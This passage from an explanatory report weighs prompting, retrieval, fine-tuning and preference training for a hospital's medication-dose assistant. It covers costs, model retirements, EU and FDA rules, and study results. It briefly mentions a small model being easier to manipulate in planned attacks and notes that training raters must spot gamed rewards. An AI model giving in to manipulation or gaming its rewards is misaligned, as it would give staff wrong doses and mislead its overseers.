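$8,000 + $5,293 + $5,200 + 3 × $3,800 = $29,893.

Only 18% of this total goes to OpenAI. Automated prompt revision would add little to it, since even GEPA's longest search, which took 7,100 trial runs, would cost about $100 at this price.

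The same questions cost very different amounts under other designs:

| Design | Cost per answer | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra with retrieval | 5.05 cents | $18,433 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol with retrieval | 1.45 cents | $5,293 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol with retrieval, instructions cached | 1.17 cents | $4,258 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini with retrieval and a shorter prompt | 0.62 cents | $2,256 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol with all 300 dose limits in a cached prompt, no search | 0.45 cents | $1,637 |
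| GPT-6 Luna with retrieval | 0.31 cents | $1,132 |

With caching, the provider stores its processing of text that opens every context, such as the system prompt. OpenAI then charges $0.10 instead of $2 per million tokens to reuse that text. The table assumes that the hospital pays twice a day to store the text, at $5 per million tokens for each 12 hours. Retrieved passages change with each question, so caching rarely lowers their cost. As a result, giving the model the whole 12,000-token dose list costs less than a third as much as searching for the right passage.

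Luna saves $4,161 a year compared with Sol, but a single $100,000 failure would cancel 24 years of that saving.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

OpenAI says fine-tuning can save money because the training examples can replace part of a long prompt and a smaller model may reach the same accuracy as a larger one. For GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI still lists prices of $5 per million training tokens, and $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens when the tuned model is used.

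Suppose 500 training examples let the hospital cut its instructions from 1,500 tokens to 300. With 4,000 tokens per example and three passes through the set, training processes 6 million tokens and costs $30. Writing and checking the examples takes ten minutes each, or $8,333 in all. The tuned model saves 0.832 cents per answer compared with Sol, so

break-even volume = extra set-up / saving per answer = $8,363 / $0.00832 ≈ 1.0 million answers.

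The hospital would need two years and nine months to reach that number. A service with 100,000 questions a day would need ten days.

Every retest that the tuned model needs and the untuned one doesn't adds $3,800 / $0.00832, or about 457,000 answers, to the break-even point. For the hospital, this is another 15 months. If it retrains once a year and retests each time, it never breaks even, because the tuned model saves only $3,037 a year. The hospital would need more than 1,250 questions a day to pay for the retest. If a program could grade four-fifths of the test answers, each retest would cost $760 and add only about 91,000 answers, so automatic tests may be a better investment than a cheaper model.

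Two other comparisons are less favorable to fine-tuning. With cached instructions on Sol, the break-even volume rises to about 1.5 million answers, even without extra retests. Fine-tuning never breaks even against GPT-6 Luna, because OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for Luna, well below the price of the tuned model. All these calculations assume that the models are equally accurate, which the hospital can only establish by testing.

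Prices also change faster than a small service can recover its investment. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports, and that model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs half the reduced price per input token. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, by contrast, will double in price when their introductory rates end on 31 December 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

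### Changing a rule, a fact, a format or a disposition

The hospital will want to change more than dose limits over the life of a service. The table shows roughly how long each change takes, not including retesting. A disposition here means a general tendency, such as caution when data are missing.

| Change | Prompting | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Own preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: a weight expires after 14 days instead of 30 | minutes | minutes, if the rule is in a document | days, to correct the examples and retrain | weeks |
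| Fact: the limit falls from 4 grams to 3 | minutes, if the prompt contains it | minutes for the file, hours to find old copies | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Format: a new field | hours, with the schema and the software that reads it | no effect | days, to rewrite every example | wasteful |
| Disposition: more caution | minutes to write, uncertain effect | little effect | weeks | weeks or months |
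| Skills | clear writing, knowledge of the task | document management, search engineering | preparing examples, training, testing | the same, plus managing raters and spotting gamed rewards |
| Undoing it | restore the old prompt | restore the old files and index | return to the old weights | return to the old weights |

Running a training job no longer takes much skill. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a web form in which the customer chooses a model, uploads a file of examples and presses a button, and it recommends using the default settings for the first job. The skill is in preparing the examples and tests. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples, while OpenAI suggests starting with 50 and adding more only if the remaining errors concern behaviour rather than missing context.

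A hospital can easily undo a change made with any of the four methods if it has kept the earlier version. If the developer made the change, the hospital can return to the old model only while the developer still offers it. Restoring an old version doesn't correct answers that staff have already acted on, so someone has to find those in the log and contact the wards.

### The price of preferences

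Developers rarely publish what they pay for preference data. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs roughly $1 to more than $10 when a human makes it and less than a cent when a model does. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, which would cost roughly $1.4 million to more than $14 million at the human rates.

The hospital could work with far fewer pairs, but pharmacists are expensive raters. Suppose two of them independently judged the same 2,000 pairs, to show where they disagree. At five minutes a pair, the labour would cost $33,333, more than the dose assistant's first year. A model could judge the same pairs for under $20, but the pharmacists would still have to check a sample, because a model that missed wrong doses when judging would train the assistant to give them.

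### Who still offers training

OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning in stages. It shut out new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it began refusing new jobs from customers who had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else on 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI says it will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the two models with listed training prices, on 14 January 2027, so a hospital that tuned one on the last permitted day could use it for eight days. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but otherwise only the training examples remain useful.

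The other large cloud companies still offer training, mostly on smaller, older or openly published models:

- **Google** made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It also offers reinforcement learning for some Gemini models, which Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes, and trains open models such as Gemma 4.
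- **Amazon** offered its own Nova models, several Llama 3 models and Claude 3 Haiku in mid-2026, as AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024. Amazon's SageMaker service covers newer open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 14B, with supervised training, DPO or reinforcement learning and no servers for the customer to manage, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).
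- **Microsoft** lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for supervised training, along with Llama, Phi and Mistral models, in its Microsoft training guide. Its mid-2026 schedule let existing customers train GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and run the result until October 2027, nine months longer than at OpenAI (Microsoft sets separate dates for tuned models).

When Microsoft is phasing out a model, it decides who counts as an existing customer by subscription, so a hospital that opens a new subscription may not have the access there that it had under its old one.

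Customers can also lose access to fine-tuning when a provider moves to a new generation of models. In a forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a live service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google planned to shut down in June 2026, at a time when no Gemini 3 model could be tuned. A deployer in that position has to fall back on prompting and retrieval, which is a reason to keep a working prompted version of any tuned service.

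### When the supplier retires a model

Deployers who never train models face the same deadlines. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, little more than a year after its release, while GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

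Providers can retire models at short notice. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Microsoft guarantees 60 days. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counted 29 models leaving Microsoft's platform within eight weeks, and Microsoft named a replacement for only nine.

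A replacement model has different weights, so even with the same prompt it may follow the hand-over rule more or less often than the old one. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the results before switching. For the dose assistant, that means at least one full retest every year or two. Each retest costs $3,800 and should be budgeted from the start. A tuned service also needs new training, and its training examples may suit the new model less well.

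Retrieval adds a second model, the embedding model, which its provider can also retire. Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule listed April 2027 as the retirement date for three of OpenAI's embedding models, and KBY Technologies lists two from Cohere that will be retired in January. Vectors from different embedding models are not comparable, so the hospital has to convert every document again and rebuild the index. The conversion costs little, but the new search may rank the 4-gram guideline above the current one where the old search did not, and the hospital would find this out only by retesting.

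Suppliers also retire tools. OpenAI scheduled its feature for storing prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026 and made its testing platform read-only, according to its notices. A hospital should therefore keep its prompts, test questions, graded answers and training examples in its own files.

### Running a model in-house

An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers avoids most of this. Nobody can withdraw the hospital's copy of the weights, and patient data stay inside the hospital's network. An open licence alone doesn't give this protection, because a vendor can still retire the copy it hosts. Microsoft's January retirements include five of its own open-weight Phi-4 models.

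Self-hosting a model is rarely cheaper at low volume. If suitable computing capacity costs $2 an hour and runs all year, the bill is $17,520, excluding pay for the people who maintain it. Sol's tokens cost 1.2 cents per answer, so the hospital would need 1.46 million answers a year, or 4,000 a day, before its token bill reached that amount. If privacy is the main concern, OpenAI charges 10% extra to process data in a chosen region with recent models, or about $438 a year here, although the data still leave the hospital.

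The more serious drawback is that a model small enough for modest hardware usually starts out much less capable than the leading hosted ones. It may also be easier to manipulate, as Qwen3 8B was in the planned attacks described earlier. However, small fine-tuned models did well at the narrow tasks of spotting unclear questions and surgical complications. The hospital could reasonably run that kind of classifier itself and leave open-ended questions to a stronger model.

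A frozen model also keeps its faults. The hospital would have to find and repair weaknesses that the developer of a hosted model might have fixed in the next version, and it would be responsible for security updates to the surrounding software.

### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider. A hospital that builds or commissions a dose assistant and puts it into service under its own name is the provider from the start, even if it trains no model.

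An organization that buys a finished product becomes the provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The use and effect of a change matter more than the method. A system prompt that turns a general chatbot into a dose adviser could meet the third condition, while fine-tuning the same chatbot to write friendlier appointment letters probably would not.

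The new provider takes on duties such as risk management, technical documentation, the required assessment and keeping logs. The original provider normally has to supply information and help, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should therefore read the contract before writing the prompt.

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models, but these rarely apply to a hospital. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Training a model with 8 billion weights on the 6 million tokens in the earlier example would therefore take 6 × 8 billion × 6 million, or about 3 × 10^17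 operations. The original training of Llama 3.1 8B took roughly 7 × 10^23, and a third of that is about 800,000 times what the hospital would use.

In the United States, a significant change to AI software that counts as a medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided that it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. Similarly, under the European Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications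 if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

For a dose assistant, a plan could cover retraining on new examples every quarter, with a fixed test set and a minimum score for release. Replacing the underlying model would be much harder to cover, because the manufacturer cannot describe or test a model that does not exist yet. If the change needs a new application, the agency aims to make a standard decision within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A cloud supplier that gives 60 days' notice could therefore switch off the old model before the manufacturer has permission to use the new one.

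## When one method is enough

Each method that the hospital adds to its assistant needs its own upkeep, and each important change may call for another $3,800 retest. It would therefore save money to know when one method will do. Practitioners usually rely on a rule, which amounts to a short argument:

1. A model fails either because it lacks knowledge or because it behaves inconsistently.
2. Retrieval repairs missing knowledge, and training repairs inconsistent behaviour.
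3. The deployer should therefore diagnose the failure first and then choose the matching method.

OpenAI's guidance, outlined in the first section, follows this rule. It attributes each failed test question to a problem with either in-context memory, where the model lacked the text it needed, or learned memory, where it had not been trained enough on the task.

OpenAI also advises deployers to get as much accuracy as they can from basic methods before turning to retrieval or fine-tuning. It says prompting alone is often enough for summaries, translation and code generation. To write a prompt, the deployer must also decide what counts as a right answer, and the test questions this produces remain useful for every later method.

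Good evidence supports starting with the prompt. In the study of surgical complications, asking about one complication at a time improved the small model more than twice as much as fine-tuning did. Patel and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt routinely moved accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points in the medical studies they reviewed. In one of those studies, on antibiotics for dental patients at risk of a heart infection, a brief instruction to answer as an expert raised average accuracy across seven models from 83.6% to 90.0%.

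But Patel and colleagues also found that better wording could not make up for medical knowledge the model lacked or for an inadequate corpus. Rewording the hospital's prompt will not lead the model to produce a 3-gram limit that exists only in the hospital's own guideline. Exhausting prompting before trying other methods makes sense when the problem is how the model behaves, but it wastes time when the model is missing a fact.

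### Errors that fit neither category

The first premise sorts all failures into two kinds, but *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) lists five causes of factual errors alone. A model may never have seen the facts of a specialised field, or its facts may be out of date. It may have seen a fact too rarely to retain it, or forgotten it during later training. Or it may know the facts and reason badly from them. Retrieval can plausibly repair the first four because it supplies the fact, but it does not repair bad reasoning.

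Under the rule, bad reasoning is a fault of behaviour, so "behaviour" covers everything except missing knowledge. This makes the first premise true almost by definition, and a deployer can learn little from such a broad category about what to train.

In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fail when given the right information. They gave 25 models 104 written radiology questions. In one condition, a system searched the reference site Radiopaedia separately for each possible answer and compiled a report for the model to read. A radiologist judged the report fully relevant for 48 questions. On those 48, the models still answered incorrectly 19% of the time on average. Some had jumped to a familiar diagnosis without checking it against the report, and others had read each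 finding correctly but failed to combine them.

Under the rule, the remedy for these errors would be training. However, OpenAI's o3 got only 2 of the 48 questions wrong, while the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights, got 27 wrong. Switching to a stronger model is another remedy, which the rule omits, and for most deployers it is much easier than training.

Inconsistent results, which OpenAI lists as a sign that the model needs training, can also come from missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday because it lacked the correct one. An assistant that answers "4 grams" every time is consistent but still lacks the fact it needs. The earlier test of placing the right passage in the context by hand is a better guide, because the errors should disappear if the model was only missing knowledge.

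### Retrieval against further training

The classic evidence for the second premise is Ovadia and colleagues' 2023 comparison. They fine-tuned models by continuing their original training on raw Wikipedia text rather than by training them on examples, because they expected supervised examples and RLHF to improve the quality of answers more than the models' knowledge. Their experiment therefore tested whether a model does better when it has been trained on a text or when the text is in its context.

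They used three models with 7 billion weights and multiple-choice questions in five subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Retrieval beat further training in 28 of the 30 comparisons. To test facts that the models could not have seen, they also wrote 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023:

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Further training | Further training with ten paraphrases |
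|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Guessing would score 25%. The models did better than that without help partly because some answers can be worked out from older knowledge.

The test suited retrieval unusually well because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection the system searched. Answering a nurse's question may require two documents, or one the hospital never wrote. But the gap of almost 30 points between retrieval and the best training result for Mistral 7B is too large for this alone to explain.

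The last column shows that training can teach a model new facts if it repeats them in different words. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models. A hospital that wanted to train its dose limits into a model would have to write many versions of each one, and write new ones whenever a limit changed. Learning new facts could also make the model less accurate about old ones, a risk that Gekhman and colleagues found.

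### Single methods in medicine

These models are now old, but a September 2026 review by Patel and colleagues covers more recent work and comes to a similar view. They searched three databases for studies published between January 2018 and May 2026, found 1,890 records, and kept 35 studies that had adapted a language model for clinical decisions and measured the result. Seventeen relied mainly on retrieval, seven on fine-tuning, and eleven on combinations.

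As earlier sections noted, retrieval did best on questions answered in a trusted guideline, and fine-tuning did best on narrow tasks with a clear standard. One fine-tuning study used data from only 350 visits to rural clinics. In children's cases, a fine-tuned GPT-3 was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for paediatricians. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

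Another team fine-tuned GPT-4o on just 20 images of heart tracings to recognise hearts that pump too weakly. The model reached 79.9% accuracy and beat the average clinician, but a conventional neural network built for the task reached 89.1%, so the best choice was not one of the four methods.

The evidence behind these patterns is weak. Patel and colleagues rated 25 studies at high risk of bias, nine at unclear risk and one at low risk. Many teams tested their system only on data similar to what they had built it with, and few checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy. Twenty-two studies were benchmark tests on a computer, and only four were prospective trials of an early system. The measures differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results.

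Another problem is that the researchers mostly chose fine-tuning for classification and retrieval for guidelines, perhaps because they already believed the rule. The review can show that each method did well on the tasks it was used for, but not that the other method would have done worse. Better studies of the same kind would not fix this, because the comparison requires testing both methods on the same questions.

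### A medical model against a search system

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) made such a comparison, and its result seems to contradict the rule. The test put 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam to two small Google models, three times each. Gemma 3 4B is a general model, and MedGemma 4B is a version of it with medical training. Each model answered with and without three passages from a medical collection.

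| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| Medically trained model | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points, which was highly significant. Retrieval made no significant difference to either model's score. With the retrieved passages, 156 of the general model's wrong answers became right, but 145 of its right answers became wrong. Buskila concludes that for models of this size, knowledge in the weights works better than knowledge in the context.

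The two sides of the comparison were far from equal, though. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the medical model on 9,275 practice questions from the same exam collection, 182,806 from Indian medical entrance exams, and about 200,000 that a larger model had generated. The training used the larger model's answers and reinforcement learning. The other side was a search through the explanations attached to the Indian questions. Buskila points out that the medical model may already have learned most of what those explanations contain.

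It is also unclear whether the training added knowledge. Google's team added no new text-only medical material when it continued the model's general training. It added medical text later, as questions with answers, at a stage the team describes as bringing out knowledge the model already has. The 6.8 points could therefore reflect practice at exam questions, which is closer to behaviour than to knowledge, and in that case the result would fit the rule.

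The questions were poorly suited to retrieval. A typical one describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, so the model has to combine several findings, and no passage contains the answer. Retrieval can still help on other exams. *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input* (Takahashi, Kadoya and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores on Japanese radiotherapy exams rose by seven to eight points when it was given textbooks and guidelines that matched the exams.

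Wind and colleagues happened to test the same two Google models on their radiology questions, with both a simple search and the multi-step system:

| | No retrieval | Simple search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| Medically trained model | 56% | 52% | 66% |

With the simple search, the general model improved modestly and the medical one got slightly worse, much as in Buskila's results. With the multi-step search, the general model scored higher than the medical model did without search. Each model answered only 104 questions, so none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. But across the four medically trained models in the study, the multi-step search raised average accuracy from 67% to 75%, a significant gain, while the simple search had no effect.

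Part of that gain came from other models. Mistral Large picked out the key concepts in each question and GPT-4o mini helped to write the report, so the small models received help with reasoning as well as documents. The search also increased the time both small models needed per question from 10 to 18 seconds to about two minutes. Still, the reports clearly contained useful information, because a radiologist who read them raised his score from 51% to 68%.

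Buskila's experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a simple search of loosely related text does little for a small model on questions that need reasoning. A hospital that must run a small model on its own computers could get the 6.8-point gain just by switching to MedGemma, which anyone can download. It should not expect the same gain from a few hundred examples of its own.

### Rewards that teach facts

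The second premise assigns behaviour to training. Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, present a hard case for it, because they used a relative of preference training to teach facts. For each training question, their method works as follows:

1. The model answers once with retrieved passages in its context and once without them.
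2. The program treats the answer with passages as the preferred one, with no human judge.
3. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely, the other answer less likely, and the passages themselves more likely.
4. The updated model answers the next questions, and the cycle repeats.

Leaving out the numbers that set the weight of each part, training tries to maximise

log sigmoid(K + A − N − m)

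K is the average per-token log-probability of the passages, A is that of the answer with the passages, and N is that of the answer without them. The margin m sets how far K + A should exceed N. This is RLHF's formula for comparisons, with documents added.

The premise is too simple, because training can evidently teach facts much better than results from the usual methods suggest. On 162 questions about recent events, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.2% before training. The best conventional training, on raw text and then on examples, raised that to 35.8%, and the new method raised it to 54.9%. The new method also beat the best conventional training by 1.5 points on medical exam questions and 4.3 points on legal ones.

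Nie and colleagues write that the rewards for answers only guide the process and do not themselves embed knowledge, so their result does not show that RLHF teaches facts. The knowledge enters through K, which raises the probability of the documents much as Ovadia and colleagues' further training did. Some of the advantage may also come from repetition. The documents on recent events total only 51,500 tokens, and the model saw the same passages repeatedly as it worked through 1,300 training questions five times. That would agree with the earlier finding that models retain facts when training repeats them.

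Nie and colleagues also never tested an untrained model with retrieval, which is the comparison a deployer most needs. A current model could read all 51,500 tokens in its context. The training took 8 hours of processor time, compared with about 1 for the conventional methods, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever the facts changed.

Newer evidence supports the other half of the premise, that training repairs behaviour. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model trained with rewards suited to each kind of task. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult health conversations that graders mark against written criteria, rose from 22.95 to 41.87 out of 100. Its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests stayed level or rose slightly. As the rule predicts, the training improved how the model handled conversations much more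 than it improved exam results. But 41.87 is still a low score, and NAVER reached it by training four specialist models and merging their skills into one, which is far more than a hospital could attempt.

### Two null results

Some comparisons have found no benefit from a more elaborate method. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o mini on six sets of 200 questions, which ranged from arithmetic to social common sense. Plain prompts averaged 74.5%. At their best settings, worked examples scored 77.8%, retrieval 78.3% and automatic prompt revision 74.3%. None of the differences they tested was significant.

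They tested very few, however. In five of the sets, they compared only the best setting with the runners-up, and in two of those five, every runner-up was the same method with a different number of examples. In the sixth, where three settings tied for first, they ran no test. On arithmetic, retrieval got 23 more questions right than the plain prompt (66.0% against 54.5%), but they did not test whether that gap was significant. The null result shows that the top settings were close, but it does not show that the methods are equal.

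The retrieval was also unusual because it fetched five solved examples of the same task for each question instead of documents, so it resembled a prompt with well-chosen examples. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a guideline would help a model that lacks the facts in it.

The second null result comes from dementia care. In *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that retrieval and better prompts both made answers more usable but not more accurate. That conclusion rests on one study of retrieval and one of prompting.

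In the retrieval study, 20 caregivers gave a retrieval system built on GPT-4 a usability score of 83.8, compared with 72.5 for ChatGPT-3.5. The two systems used different models, so the higher score may have nothing to do with retrieval. Usability scores also don't measure accuracy. In the prompting study, 12 experts judged answers to 32 care scenarios. The improved prompt made the answers more relevant and easier to act on, but not more accurate, trustworthy or safe.

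Accuracy may have had little room to improve. In another study in the same review, clinicians found plain ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 questions from caregivers to be 93% factually accurate, with nothing invented or harmful. If a model already answers accurately, documents and prompts can mostly change the presentation. This fits the rule, but studies this small are weak evidence for it.

The dementia studies show why the hospital has to measure the assistant's accuracy separately from how helpful staff find it. After an upgrade, nurses could say in a survey that the assistant is much more helpful even though it gives just as many wrong doses.

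### Whether reasoning replaces retrieval

If stronger models need less help, using only one method should become easier to justify over time. The medical studies described earlier had conflicting results on whether reasoning models benefit from retrieval, and Wind and colleagues provide broader evidence. The six largest models in their study scored between 76% and 86% without help, and as a group they did not improve significantly with either kind of search.

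Size, reasoning ability and starting score are hard to separate in these results. A model that already gets 89 of 104 questions right has only 15 left to gain. The share of errors that retrieval removed is therefore a fairer measure than the gain in points:

| Model | Reasoning model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with multi-step search | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | no | 49 | 69 | 36% |
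| Qwen 3 8B | yes | 69 | 79 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 79 | 89 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | no | 79 | 80 | 4% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 85 | 92 | 37% |
| Qwen 3 235B | yes | 85 | 86 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 85 | 83 | none |
| o3 | yes | 89 | 91 | 13% |

The first two models are small and the other six are the largest in the study. By this measure, GPT-5 benefited as much as Ministral 8B, and the small reasoning model Qwen 3 8B benefited far more than the large Qwen model. GPT-4 Turbo, which is not a reasoning model, gained almost nothing. The numbers are too small to rank the models, since GPT-5 and o3 differ by only five questions. They also do not support a general claim that reasoning makes retrieval unnecessary.

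The questions also covered published radiology, which probably appears many times in large models' training data. Newer models will presumably need even less help with such material, but they will still need the hospital's own limits.

### The missing comparison

A fair test of the rule would compare all four methods on the same model and questions. None of the studies described here does that with RLHF or DPO. Patel and colleagues included DPO in their search terms and would have accepted studies of reinforcement learning, but neither forms a group among their 35 studies. Savage and colleagues compared original, fine-tuned and DPO-trained models but left out retrieval. The closest is *Med-R³* (2025), which compares prompting, retrieval, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B, but its reinforcement learning did not use human preferences. A suitable study may exist elsewhere,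 but until one turns up, claims about how RLHF ranks against the other methods rest on comparing results from different experiments.

One reason for the gap is that almost every model people test has already been through RLHF or similar preference training, so the effect of that training is usually hidden in the score a study reports for its "base" model. A proper test would have to start with an open model from before that stage. It could then switch each of the four methods on or off, which gives 16 combinations. With Buskila's 1,273 questions and three repetitions, that would take 61,104 answers, four times as many as Buskila collected. A university could afford this, but gathering good preference data for the same task would be harder.

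### Where a single method has sufficed

None of these studies showed a method reaching the 99.6% accuracy at which the hospital broke even. One method has been enough only in the weaker sense that it matched the people or systems it was compared with, or that adding another method brought no measurable gain.

Prompting alone has been enough when the context contained the necessary information and the task was easy to state. One of Krazius and colleagues' six sets consists of yes-or-no questions, each with the passage needed to answer it. A plain prompt scored 90.0%, and adding any number of worked or retrieved examples, or repeatedly revising the prompt, did not improve the score. A similar hospital task is checking whether a discharge letter mentions a follow-up appointment.

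Retrieval has been enough when a small, authoritative collection contained the answer. In one study reviewed by Patel and colleagues, a system with 239 pages of guidelines advised on testing for prostate cancer. It agreed with the guidelines in 95.5% of cases, compared with 62.3% for junior doctors working from memory and 74.1% for those who could look things up. The system also used a carefully staged prompt, as do many systems classed as retrieval alone.

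A second case involved advice on the contrast agents that patients receive before a scan. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* reports that retrieval cut a small local model's hallucinations from 8 to 0 in 100 fictional consultations. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Retrieval was enough to eliminate the observed hallucinations, but a radiologist still preferred GPT-4o mini's answers.

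Fine-tuning has been enough for choosing between fixed labels when the input contained the evidence and experts had labelled plenty of examples. Savage and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned the rule for recognising urinary infections almost perfectly, and adding DPO did not improve them. Such results hold only for cases like those in training. In Adiniaev and colleagues' review, the accuracy of a fine-tuned model that sorted brain scans into three groups fell from 94% to 86% on scans from another source. A second model, which predicted patients' scores on a memory test, explained 90% of the variation in its own data but only 25% in outside data. A hospital that buys a fine-tuned classifier should therefore test it on its own patients before relying on it.

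RLHF has been enough when the reader could judge the answer. Raters favoured the small InstructGPT model, which had preference training but no retrieved documents, because they wanted a clear response to an ordinary request and could see whether they had got one. For drafting the canteen menu, a model that has already had this training will usually do with a one-line prompt. No study described here shows that RLHF is enough where errors are serious and hard to see. A wrong dose is one such error, because a nurse who has to ask for the dose can't tell whether the answer is right.

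## Combining methods

The hospital's assistant already combines three methods. It follows a system prompt, retrieves the hospital's documents and runs on a model that its developer trained with RLHF. Whether adding another method is worthwhile depends on how it affects the ones already in place.

### Depending, adding and interfering

One method can depend on another. A system prompt works because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, and it would do little for a model that had only learned to continue text. When two methods are combined, their gains can add up, or the methods can interfere and bring less than the sum of their separate gains, sometimes less than one method alone.

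To find out which relation holds, a deployer can put the same questions to four versions of the system, with neither method, with each alone and with both. If the scores are N, A, B and AB, the interaction is

I = AB − A − B + N

| Relation | Test | Example: N, A, B, AB |
|---|---|---|
| A depends on B | A adds almost nothing alone but helps once B is present | 60, 60, 70, 80 (I = +10) |
| Gains add | I is close to zero | 60, 65, 70, 75 (I = 0) |
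| A and B interfere | I is negative | 60, 65, 70, 71 (I = −4) |
| A and B interfere badly | both together score below the better one alone | 60, 65, 70, 67 (I = −8) |

A negative result near the top of the scale can be misleading. If each of two methods alone lifts accuracy from 70% to 90%, combining them cannot produce the full 40-point gain, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The test also needs four times as many answers as a plain comparison of two versions to reach the same precision, because it takes twice as many versions and twice as many questions per version. Few published studies are that large.

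How far the gains from different methods add up can also depend on what is measured. In tests by Levy and colleagues, the combined gain in search ranking was far smaller than the sum of the separate gains, while gains in how faithfully answers followed the passages added up almost completely. A stronger answering model also helped their simplest pipeline much more than their most elaborate one, so a better model and a better search partly substituted for each other.

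### RAFT

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) published all four scores for the small model Llama 2 7B in *RAFT*. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers without documents, then tested it with and without retrieval. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about medical research, answering questions that need more than one Wikipedia article, and writing commands for three software libraries. The last column gives the results of their own training method.

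| Task | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Both | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 56.5 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.5 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| HuggingFace commands | 0.2 | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub commands | 0.0 | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow commands | 0.0 | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

The two methods raised scores on the medical questions by 2.3 and 3.2 points separately and by 15.1 points together. On the HuggingFace commands, adding documents lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 18 points. The same two methods on the same model reinforced each other on one task and interfered badly on another. The near-zero scores in the first column exaggerate the value of fine-tuning, since the model without it often lost marks for the form of its answers, but they do not explain why documents made a fine-tuned model worse. Zhang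 and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on questions without documents had not learned to pick out the useful information in a document.

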